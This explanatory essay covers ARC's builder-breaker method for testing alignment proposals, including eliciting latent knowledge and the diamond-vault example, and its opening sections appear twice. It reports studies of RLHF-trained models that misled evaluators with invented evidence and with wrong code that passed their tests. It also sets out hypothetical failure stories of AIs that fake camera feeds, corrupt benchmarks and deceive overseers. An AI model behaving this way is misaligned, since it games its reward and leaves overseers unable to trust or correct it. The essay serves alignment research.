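# The builder-breaker method and the demand that alignment proposals survive every counterexample

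## Two ways to judge an alignment proposal

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Researchers have proposed many ways to train such systems, and they have to judge most of these proposals before anyone has built the very capable systems they are meant for. The builder-breaker method is one way to do this. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker looks for a situation in which it would fail. One plausible failure is enough to reject the proposal, however unlikely that failure is.

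The method comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works mainly on theory. Paul Christiano founded it in April 2021 and described it in *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021) as focused on "intent alignment". He returned as executive director in 2026.

Christiano explained on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that a system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do. The definition concerns the system's aims, so competence is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it.

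### A model that learned to look right

Most chatbots are trained partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano did some of the founding work on it at OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in 2026. People compare answers and pick the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The method depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

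Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when people find that hard. They chose two tasks with answer keys. In the first, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after RLHF and did not know which were which.

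For the questions, the team tried two reward models. One imitated the judgments of people who had assessed such answers without a time limit, and the other was trained on public votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. The team had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so it rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how its evaluators checked programs.

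| Training signal | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after | Change in approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, ratings without a time limit | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

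Training raised the evaluators' approval but barely changed correctness. The models' arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and used invented or selectively quoted evidence more effectively. Their wrong programs became harder to read and tended to pass every test the evaluators thought to write. When the team trained on the answer key instead, correctness did improve and the evaluators accepted wrong outputs far less often, so the problem seems to be the approval signal rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small (7 billion parameters) and the judges were hurried, so I would not assume the exact percentages apply to a current system.

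## Two ways to judge an alignment proposal

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. Researchers have proposed many ways of training such systems, and they must judge most of these proposals before anyone has built the very capable systems the proposals are for. One way to judge them is the builder-breaker method, in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a situation where it would fail. One plausible failure is enough to reject the proposal, even if that failure is unlikely.

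The method comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works mainly on theory. Paul Christiano founded it in April 2021 and described it in *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021) as focused on "intent alignment". He returned as executive director in 2026.

Christiano said on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that a system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do. The definition concerns the system's aims, not how competent it is.

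### A model that learned to look right

Most chatbots are trained partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano did some of the founding work on it at OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in 2026. In RLHF, people compare answers and pick the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The method depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

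Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when people find it hard to judge a model's output. They chose two tasks with answer keys. In one, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after RLHF training and did not know which were which.

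For the questions, the team tried two reward models. One was trained to imitate people who had judged such answers without a time limit, and the other was trained on public votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how their evaluators checked programs.

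| Training signal | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after | Change in approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, ratings without a time limit | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

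Training raised evaluators' approval but barely improved correctness. The models' arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and their invented evidence became more convincing. Their wrong programs became harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator thought to write. When the team trained on the answer key instead, correctness improved and evaluators mistook wrong outputs for correct ones far less often, so the problem seems to be the approval signal rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small (about 7 billion parameters) and the evaluators were hurried, so the exact percentages probably do not carry over to current systems.

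The mechanism is more general than the experiment. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked it out for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. The rate of agreement on a given prompt then changes by

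Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)],

where A is 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 otherwise, and both terms run over the answers of the model before training. For small β this comes down to comparing two averages: agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher, on average, than correcting ones. A slight lean among the human raters can be enough. Something like this reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o for excessive flattery, an episode that *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) places alongside the laboratory findings. Users can notice flattery, though. A fabricated statistic in a field they do not know is much harder to catch.

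Alignment researchers worry most about where this leads once no one can check a system's work. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes models that keep pursuing reward after developers penalise bad behaviour, and that try harder to avoid the penalty. A powerful enough model of this kind might escape human control to cheat without being caught. He calls it "egregious misalignment" when an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction.

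### Sorting a thousand numbers

Computer scientists have long had two ways of grading an algorithm, and the two grades can differ widely, as they do for quicksort. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing one item, the pivot, and comparing every other item with it. It puts smaller items on one side and larger ones on the other, then repeats the procedure on each side. Suppose the pivot is always the first item in the list.

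When a list is in random order, the pivot usually lands somewhere in the middle and the pieces shrink quickly. Sorting *n* items takes an average of 2(*n* + 1)*H* − 4*n* comparisons, where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. For 1,000 items, that is about 11,000. When the list is already in order, the pivot, the first item, is the smallest, so all the other items end up on one side. The first pass then takes 999 comparisons, the next takes 998, and so on down to 1, for a total of 499,500, about 45 times the average.

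Average-case analysis gives quicksort the first number and worst-case analysis gives it the second. Both are correct, but the average depends on which lists are likely to turn up. Here it assumes that every order is equally likely, which makes a sorted list very rare. In practice, people often sort lists that are already in order, and early versions of quicksort that used the first item as the pivot hit the worst case on those lists.

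Unlike an average over random lists, a worst-case bound also protects against an opponent who chooses the data. In 1998 the computer scientist Doug McIlroy wrote a program that monitors quicksort as it runs and generates data that forces its slowest behaviour. It worked even on the carefully tuned version he had helped write five years earlier.

Like McIlroy's program, RLHF can find flaws that random sampling would almost never hit. The training searches for outputs with high reward, and it can settle on outputs that score well only because the reward is mistaken. A research summary from the Alignment Research Center describes a related concern, that training usually aims at average performance, which can leave the probability of rare and very harmful events more or less uncontrolled.

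### The two standards

The **worst-case standard** rejects a proposal if it has any plausible failure story, regardless of how likely that story is. A failure story is a sequence of events, consistent with what is known, in which the proposal produces a badly misaligned or uncompetitive system. Christiano set out this rule in 2021. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring!*, a recruitment notice for early 2022, states the ambition behind it, which is to find strategies that keep working however far developers scale up machine learning and however the models work inside.

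A proposal meets this standard if it describes a precise method and people have tried hard to find a plausible story in which it fails, but haven't found one. This is weaker than a proof because nobody can define every possible future the way a mathematician can define every possible order of a list. Deciding whether a failure story is plausible therefore remains a matter of judgement.

Under the **reliability standard**, a proposal succeeds if its measured or estimated failure rate is low enough for the intended use. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is an example of this approach. AI systems looked for ways to reduce ten specific alignment failures, each of which a public benchmark or an automated audit could score, and the study compared the systems with 28 human researchers.

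Someone applying the reliability standard would take the 65.1 percent rate measured by Wen and colleagues as a starting point, give the evaluators more time or an AI assistant, and measure again. Someone applying the worst-case standard would reject training on raw approval without needing the experiment, because a model that knows more than its judges could win approval by looking right. They would reject it even if the measured rate were 1 percent.

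Measurement requires somebody to know the right answer. Wen and colleagues had answer keys, but there may be none for a system well beyond human ability. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) treats this as a central difficulty, because researchers cannot measure the alignment of such a system directly and must instead measure proxies, such as honesty tests, and then judge how far the results apply. Proxies can mislead badly. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. The method had separated good from bad programs almost perfectly (99.3 percent, where 50 is guessing) in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than guessing on the model that had picked up its misleading habits from ordinary RLHF.

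The Alignment Research Center concedes that the worst-case standard may lead it to completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. Similarly, anyone who judged algorithms strictly by their worst case would have rejected quicksort in 1959, but programmers still widely use versions of it.

### Why a safe method may go unused

It is easy to make a model safe if cost and performance don't matter. For example, a model that refuses every request will never deceive anyone, but nobody will use it. Alignment researchers therefore want methods to be **competitive**, meaning that the aligned system should cost little more than the unaligned system it would replace and perform almost as well.

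In sorting, the median-of-medians pivot rule guarantees a reasonably central pivot, which removes quicksort's worst case, but finding the pivot takes so much work that programmers generally don't use it. They use introsort instead, which runs ordinary quicksort and switches to a slower, safer algorithm only when it detects trouble. An alignment method would need to be more like introsort, which gets its guarantee with little extra work.

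In the interview with Filan, Christiano gave one reason people might not choose a safer but less efficient option. If handing work to AI is far more efficient than any alternative, anyone who declines falls behind, and getting everyone to decline together is a hard coordination problem. The same pressure exists inside a company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between building stronger models, serving customers and safety research, with a reference split of 50, 45 and 5 percent. Computing power used for safety neither serves customers nor builds stronger models, so each increase takes away from something else the developer wants.

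Competitiveness is also part of what Christiano means when he says that existing methods might "break down". In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, he defines this as the point where nobody can use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. He puts the chance of that happening before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30 percent. In the other 70–80 percent of cases, the methods could work in principle, but he thinks developers could still lose control by applying them badly. Worst-case research is mostly meant for cases where the methods break down. Careful measurement helps more when the methods could work, which is the likelier case by his estimate, though it doesn't necessarily account for more of the risk.

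### Ideas, labour and experiments

A research field can be short of ideas, labour or experiments. It is **idea-limited** when new ideas would speed progress more than extra workers or experiments would. It is **labour-limited** when more hours of competent work would help most, because people already know what to try but have not yet done it. It is **experiment-limited** when researchers are mostly waiting for results, often because they lack the computing power to train and test large models. Limited computing power came up in ten of the 25 interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), as a trade-off between serving the public and doing research.

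The harm from a shortage depends on whether something else can replace the scarce input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) develops this point for labour and computing power in AI research. If labour can replace experiments, a laboratory short of chips can compensate by hiring more people. Otherwise, the scarcest input limits progress, and further hiring achieves very little.

The standard a research group uses to judge proposals affects which resource seems scarce. Judging a proposal by its reliability means training models, running them many times and often paying people to check the results. The study by Wen and colleagues took 150 hours of human evaluation for two tasks. Judging a proposal by its worst case may take an afternoon at a whiteboard. A group that can reject proposals that fast will soon run out of them, and will notice the lack of ideas more than a group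 waiting for its next training run. So when worst-case researchers report that ideas are the bottleneck, this may be partly a fact about alignment and partly a result of the standard they use.

Automation could shift the balance further. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes systems that automate work on problems that come with a score, but cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

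## 2021: Christiano's rule for rejecting proposals

Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and left in 2021, according to TIME. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread from that spring, he said he left largely to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems. *My research methodology* (2021) describes how he does this work. He wrote that most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on detailed facts about neural networks, such as what they learn and how they change with scale, and he wanted a technique that didn't.

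Christiano applied this standard only to egregious misalignment, which he at first called "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". Two readers objected, one of them arguing that strong optimisation for almost any goal leads to it by default. Christiano defended the phrase but replaced it with a plainer one. He compared the failure to a computer that, after unzipping a malicious file, records every keystroke and sends it to a stranger. Software written without precautions may well allow this, but it is so far from what any user wants that careful programmers should be able to rule it out entirely, however compression turns out to work. Few failures can be ruled out this way. For example, he would not expect anyone to design a bridge that stays up even in the worst case. He added that a failure can be clear-cut enough to rule out in principle and still be hard to avoid.

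### The search procedure

Christiano starts from an "unaligned benchmark", a sketch of the AI that developers could build if they ignored alignment. He also uses it to judge whether a proposal is competitive. He then alternates between thinking of an algorithm that might do better and a story of how that algorithm could fail. His next step depends on where he is stuck.

| Where the search stands | What Christiano does next |
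| --- | --- |
| He has no failure story for some class of algorithms | He looks for a story that defeats the whole class |
| He still has none | He specifies the algorithm in more detail, which makes failures easier to find |
| The algorithm is precise and he still has none | He wants someone to implement it and see how it works |
| Every algorithm he knows has a failure story | He tries to design a new one that handles those stories |
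| He can't think of a new algorithm | He adds detail to the stories and checks them for contradictions |
| The stories hold up and he is still stuck | He tries to combine them into a general account of why alignment may be impossible |

A commenter on the post pointed out that researchers in programming languages use much the same loop, which they call counterexample-guided synthesis. The goal has the form

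∃x ∀y P(x, y),

which here means that some proposal x is safe in every plausible world y. It is hard to search over all proposals and all worlds at once, so the loop keeps a short list of the worlds that have caused trouble so far:

1. Choose a proposal x.
2. Look for a world y in which x is unsafe. If there is none, stop.
3. Add y to the list, find a new x that is safe in every world on the list, and return to step 2.

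In programming, x is a program and y might be an input, and software can often prove that no bad input exists. In alignment, a person has to do step 2, and failing to think of a bad world doesn't prove that there isn't one. Another commenter raised this, arguing that a claim about every plausible story requires understanding how the algorithm behaves. Christiano replied that the difference between finding no failure story and proving that none exists hardly matters until somebody has an algorithm that nobody can break, which he thought was a long way off. Once somebody had one, researchers would look for an argument that no failure story can exist.

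### Human feedback

Christiano's simplest example is close to RLHF. An AI sees through cameras and acts through motors. It learns to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The AI then searches for the plan with the highest predicted rating.

In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the people rating it. Some plans gain influence in ways that the AI's predictive model captures but no human would notice. The AI could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show people a fake outcome, which can look better than anything it could really achieve. Searching for the plan with the best-looking video therefore leads to one that secretly gathers resources and fakes the result.

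One commenter retold this with dim goblins supervising an AI as clever as a person. The goblins reward it for every piece of assembled furniture they see. It learns to block their view and drag in furniture from the office next door, and the goblins conclude it can make furniture out of nothing.

Christiano thought this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain, and might take a long time to appear. But he saw nothing in the story that contradicted what he knew about the world, so he rejected human feedback as a solution for the worst case. To check the story, he suggested making it more concrete. For instance, the AI might be designing a computing cluster and earn a higher rating by corrupting the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. It might do this using configuration files with security holes that nobody understands and an innocent-looking email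 that enlists an outside attacker.

### Iterated amplification

In **iterated amplification**, AI assistants help a person oversee an AI during training, for example by pointing out consequences of a plan that the person missed. Christiano told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the human's role becomes minimal by the end of training. Several copies of the current AI then act together as the overseer, and the hope is that the AI remains aligned at each step.

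Christiano's failure story for amplification begins with an AI that learns how the world works from a huge collection of videos. Training tries many models of physics and selects one that predicts the videos well. That model also predicts things no camera shows, such as what code is running on someone's computer. These predictions are worth a lot of money, and nothing can replace them.

Before trusting the model, the overseers would want to know why training selected it. But finding the model took far more computation than the trained AI can do when someone asks it a question, and the intermediate results, such as summary statistics for each half of the videos, are too large for the AI to have memorised. There is therefore no obvious way to split the work into pieces that assistants could check. Amplification then fails one half of the rule or the other. If the overseers refuse to use the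 model, their AI is uncompetitive. If they use it, the AI may choose a plan in which computers out of view hack the cameras, and the overseers have no way to find out.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who created the Alignment Newsletter, asked Christiano what had changed his mind. Shah recalled that people had raised a similar difficulty around 2016, asking how overseers who knew only one language could check a translation. Christiano answered that he had probably always been able to tell some story in which amplification failed, but until mid-2017 he thought that something like it might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he had decided that it needed more fundamental ingredients. So he did not reject amplification as soon as he could tell a story in which it failed. He also saw no clear distinction between making big changes to an algorithm and replacing it.

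### Imitative generalization

**Imitative generalization** is meant to fix the problem of a world model that people can't inspect. It searches only among descriptions of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants, and looks for one that people find plausible and that lets them predict the videos. They could then use the same description to work out whether somebody is tampering with the cameras.

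Christiano left many details open, but in effect the search gives each description z the score

log P(z) + log P(D | z).

Here P(z) is how plausible people find z before they look at the data, and P(D | z) is the probability they would give the videos, D, if they relied on z.

Suppose that the best description is about atoms. It predicts what people do by simulating their atoms, and it predicts the videos by reading them bit by bit off the simulated computer that stores them. Let h be an extra fact that people care about, such as which atoms make up a camera and what tampering with it would look like. Adding h cannot raise the first term, because two claims together are never more probable than one alone. It leaves the second term unchanged, because the atoms already predict the videos. A description without h therefore scores at least as well, and usually better. People may end up with a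 description that predicts every pixel but that they can't use to tell whether the scene is real.

When Christiano looked at this story more closely, he found that it was impossible, so imitative generalization survived for the moment. The simulation has to include the computer itself, and a computer simulating itself and everything around it atom by atom would need more memory than its own atoms could provide.

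Christiano then repaired the story. An AI of limited size has to model some parts of the world roughly, at a high level, but its concepts could still be more basic than ours, or just alien. Facts connecting those concepts to cameras and people would still lower the first term without raising the second. He thought this version could probably happen, although he allowed that further work might reveal other contradictions, and he went back to improving or replacing the method.

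The contradiction didn't save the proposal, because the story still worked without atoms. To save it, Christiano would have needed a contradiction in something every version of the story relies on, such as the claim that the extra facts don't improve the predictions.

A commenter doubted that even the original story ended in egregious misalignment, suggesting that people would notice they couldn't predict the things they cared about and send the AI back to search again. They might, but another search with the same scoring would have the same problem. If they never got a description they could trust, the method would be uncompetitive, which is enough for Christiano to reject it.

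### What makes a story plausible

Christiano set a low bar for calling a story plausible, telling Shah that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible". Under his stricter definition, a story is plausible if there is some plausible way to fill in all its details. Nobody can fill in all of them, so he adds details until he is fairly convinced that the rest could be filled in plausibly, and he drops the story if it contradicts itself or something he knows.

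Shah gave Christiano a story that fits almost any algorithm. Developers train a model but fail to consider some circumstance C. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in C, and then C happens. The story is hard to call implausible, so if it counts as a failure story, Christiano's method would reject almost every algorithm.

Christiano replied that this is roughly where he starts. He would then ask why that rule of thumb would lead the AI to kill people in that circumstance. He would usually describe the kind of model that training produced, which has to behave well on the training data and dangerously elsewhere. Then he would test his own story by looking for a different model that does better on the training data or is easier to learn. If one exists, training would probably have produced it instead, and the story fails.

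Christiano agreed that applying the rule takes discretion, since he cannot specify a billion parameters one by one. Shah said he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions and would struggle to use the method himself. Ben Pace, who recommended the post to readers of the forum LessWrong, also thought that whether a failure story is plausible and whether an algorithm is "sufficiently doomed" are judgement calls. This reliance on judgement is a serious weakness if the rule is supposed to let a whole field agree on which proposals have failed, but it matters less to one researcher deciding what to work on next.

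Another commenter, Ofer, described a way that every competitive method relying on AI helpers could fail. He suggested that any model clever enough to be useful for alignment might be too complex for people to trust without help from another model. He compared this with evolution, which seems to have produced no creature between the first mammal and humans that was both useful enough and simple enough. Ofer's story explains why people might fail to catch a dangerous helper, but it doesn't explain how the helper reasons or why it acts against them, which Christiano would ordinarily ask about next.

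A commenter noted that a loose standard for how plausible a failure story must be would rule out any scheme whose failure is logically and physically possible, while a strict standard would count only likely failures. Christiano saw no need for a firm line. He was content for the best remaining failure story to become less plausible over time, until it was obviously not worth worrying about.

His own stories are often strange. They feature neural networks that simulate physics at a low level or deduce conclusions from axioms, which no real network is likely to do so neatly. He gave three reasons for taking them seriously:

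- Powerful models will probably do something similar to logical deduction and physical modelling as part of their messier thinking.
- He hadn't seen any alignment method that works *because* a model is complex, so a method that fails on simple cognition will probably fail on complex cognition too.
- A messy model is more likely to contain some part that people can understand, but less likely to consist entirely of such parts.

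The argument depends mostly on the middle reason, which is based on the methods he had seen by 2021. A method that exploited some regularity of large trained networks would be a counterexample to that reason. He thought a method was more likely to do the reverse, handling simple cognition but failing on complex cognition. In that case he would start with the simple stories and move on to the harder ones. He also excluded stories in which the AI is too weak to matter, because nobody needs a worst-case solution for a model that can't understand roughly what people want.

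He can also exclude a story by adding an assumption about the world. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence. Anyone who accepts it can discard stories in which the aligned AI works as intended but loses to a rival whose goals are easier to pursue. The assumption might be false, but critics can dispute it because it is explicit.

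One commenter had designed an agent whose safety interlocks fail only if the agent badly mispredicts what happens when it tampers with its own hardware. The commenter asked whether Christiano would accept another kind of assumption, that such a misprediction is very unlikely. Accepting it would bring back the reliability standard, because a researcher could dismiss almost any failure story by assuming that its key step is rare.

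### What would count as success

The better of the search's two successful outcomes is a precise algorithm that nobody can break. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked whether Christiano would want anything more before such an algorithm produced a superintelligence. Christiano said he would want a lot more before using it anywhere that failure would be catastrophic. He listed proofs of whatever properties researchers can prove, tests on inputs chosen to cause trouble, and training runs made as unfavourable as possible without breaking the assumptions behind the safety argument. He also hoped the argument would eventually depend on quantities people can measure, such as whether an aligned system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much to train. ARC now hopes to estimate one such quantity, the probability of catastrophic failure, from the structure a model acquires in training.

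The other outcome is a general account of why alignment is hard. If many failure stories share a cause, researchers may be able to describe a simple situation in which egregious misalignment looks inevitable, and identify which extra assumptions would avoid it. A commenter compared this to how the distributed computing theorist Nancy Lynch described her work on impossibility proofs. She and her colleagues would try to prove a task impossible until they got stuck, then look for an algorithm until they got stuck again.

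Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that seems to work, meaning that nobody can tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment. He expected many readers to find this too high, and in *My research methodology* he defended the upper figure with what he called "a soup of optimistic intuitions". The problem had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier. Misalignment this extreme felt avoidable to him, at least for a known technique like machine learning. Modern machine learning also consists largely of simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at scale, so he thought perhaps an alignment method could do the same.

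His most interesting reason was that in mathematics and computer science, he wrote, people surprisingly often either solve a theoretical problem or find a clear explanation of why they can't. He had seen no such explanation for alignment. But those problems mostly have exact statements, and he admitted that alignment doesn't, although he suspected that there was a precise problem underlying it. His sense of progress is weak evidence too, because for part of that decade he was hopeful about iterated amplification. He used these reasons only to justify spending a few years on the question himself, and they are reasonable grounds for that. He still counted feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method.

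### Graphs, ciphers and stories about the world

A sorted list is a complete counterexample to the claim that quicksort with the first item as its pivot is always fast, and anyone can check this by running the sort and counting the comparisons. Christiano acknowledged that his failure stories differ from such counterexamples in an important way, and he expected the difference to put off traditional theorists.

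He argued that the two kinds of work are more similar than they seem. A theorist often starts with a vague hard case, such as a graph (a network of points and connecting lines) made up of two dense clusters with only two lines between them. The theorist explains how an algorithm would fail on it and rarely needs to write out the whole graph. Christiano also starts with a vague story and makes it more precise. He can specify some parts completely, such as the formal language used by a model that reasons by logical deduction and the order in which it searches for proofs.

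The comparison describes well how researchers come up with hard cases, but it works less well for settling disagreements about them. A theorist can leave the graph vague because everyone knows it could be written out, and doing so would end the argument. A story about the world always has more details to fill in, as Christiano conceded. Specifying a toy model exactly shows how it behaves, but people can still disagree about whether training would ever produce anything like it.

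Early cryptography is a better match, because cryptographers also once lacked exact definitions. Christiano describes their method as telling a story about how somebody learns something about your secret. Over time this turned into definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that an encrypted message gives an attacker with realistic computing power no useful information about its contents, apart from things like its length. Researchers could then check a cipher against the definition without thinking of every possible attack. Alignment had no equivalent in 2021. Most areas of theoretical computer science get past the informal stage quickly, but Christiano noted that few people had yet worked on alignment in this way, so it was hard to say that alignment was taking unusually long.

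Wei Dai drew the opposite lesson and asked why the history of cryptography hadn't made Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano wasn't sure, but said he might become more pessimistic if he went through cases where experts' analyses had failed in subtle and surprising ways. It seemed to him that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a practical system before anyone builds it, and that systems fail mostly because people don't give security enough priority. He also doubted how far the analogy holds, because cryptographers defend against attackers who already exist, whereas alignment researchers are trying to avoid creating one.

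Christiano proposed a test using SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers. The test would compare the model in a published security proof of SSH with the software people run. He guessed that experts already knew of a serious gap between the two, or that an interested outsider could find one with moderate effort. He didn't think a gap like this discredited the proof, because he believed people expect such proofs to rule out large classes of attack, not every attack.

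## December 2021: the game played on one problem

Later in 2021, ARC published a long worked example of its method. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the search as a game between a builder and a breaker, and play it on a single problem. Mark Xu worked at ARC, and Ajeya Cotra at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

Their problem, **eliciting latent knowledge** (ELK), is how to train a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. In Christiano's example of human feedback, for instance, an AI's plan fakes what the cameras show. The AI could predict the fake scene, so in some sense it knew the scene was fake. If people could get it to tell them, they could reject the plan.

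### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that protects a diamond. The building is full of sensors and machinery that can stop even sophisticated thieves. People can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI does it.

One part of the AI, the **predictor**, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. As in Christiano's example, the AI then chooses the plan whose predicted video should get the highest rating from people. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or cover the camera with a screen that shows the diamond safely in place. The video would look perfect, so people would rate it highly.

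Extra cameras would help, but the authors didn't want to rely on them, because a clever enough plan might fool every sensor at once. They also thought it would be dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

They propose asking the AI instead. To predict correctly what the camera will show, the predictor has to account for the screen somewhere in its calculations. The authors add a **reporter**, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer is "no", people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work. The hard part is training the reporter to answer honestly.

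### The rules of a round

Each round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. It describes how the predictor works and how people answer questions.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope training will produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
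5. The builder can argue that the scenario is implausible. They may ask for more detail until a contradiction appears, or argue that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find a new test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. In practice, the builder often revises the hoped-for reporter before changing strategy, for example by borrowing ideas from the bad reporter.

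A wrong answer is not enough for the breaker to win. The breaker has to show three things:

- **The model understood the question.** It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the words involved.
- **Its answer was clearly wrong.** The question should usually concern something concrete that people can easily understand, such as whether the diamond is in the room.
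- **It knew the answer was wrong.** The best evidence is a model that correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

A plan that quickly swaps the diamond for a fake meets all three conditions. The answer is much less clear when a thief replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years, so the authors leave such cases aside. They also wouldn't accept a counterexample about miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, because the idea is too vague for most answers about it to be clearly wrong.

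The authors have no formal definition of knowledge. They look for signs of it, such as a feature of the model's calculations that reliably tracks a fact and, by doing so, improves the model's predictions. People ultimately have to judge. Shah had found the same reliance on judgement in Christiano's original rule, but this version requires less of it. The players still have to agree that the test case is plausible and that the model gave a clearly false answer to a straightforward question, but they don't have to agree that the case ends in catastrophe. The authors thought that every strategy they knew of failed this test unambiguously. If a strategy ever failed only in debatable cases, they would count that as significant progress.

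### The first round

Nobody can train the reporter on the hardest questions, because nobody knows the answers. The builder therefore starts with easy ones. A weak AI operates the vault, and people can follow everything it does. It sometimes tries to tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. People answer questions about what happened, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The builder hopes it will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI takes over. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes this as plausible at first sight, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening and the reporter only needs to put it into words.

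The breaker's test case is a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram in which nodes stand for facts about the world and arrows show which facts depend on which others, and with what probabilities. Inference is using the net to work out how likely some facts are, given others that are known.

In the test case, people also reason with a Bayes net, but it differs from the predictor's. The predictor might have a node for every position in space, recording what is there. People might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

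The builder hopes for a **direct translator**. This reporter finds the diamond among the predictor's positions, checks which human description covers that position, and answers accordingly. The breaker points out that training could produce a **human simulator** instead. This reporter takes only the actions and the video, including the part the predictor expects to see next, and works out what a person would conclude from them. The two reporters answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?" like this:

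| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Appears in training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake picture | No | Yes | No |

The reporters differ only in the last case, which training leaves out because people would get it wrong. Adding easy questions therefore doesn't help. Mistakes in the training answers favor the human simulator, which reproduces them and so scores better than the honest reporter. If there are no mistakes, training favors neither reporter. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a blog post for general readers, compares the result to a coin flip.

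For the rest of the game, the authors assume that the training answers are perfect. They reason that a method that favoured the honest reporter with perfect data would also tolerate a small number of errors.

The breaker has won the round because nothing in the strategy prevents training from producing the human simulator. The breaker does not have to show that this outcome is likely.

### Why the builder can't say that Bayes nets are unrealistic

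"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" accepts that no real model will reason with one tidy Bayes net. A real model will use shortcuts and different methods for different situations, probably including some that nobody has thought of. The builder still can't use this as a defence. A predictor that works like a Bayes net is logically and physically possible, so the strategy has to work in that case too, however unlikely it is. The builder has to show either that the case is impossible or that training would still find the honest reporter.

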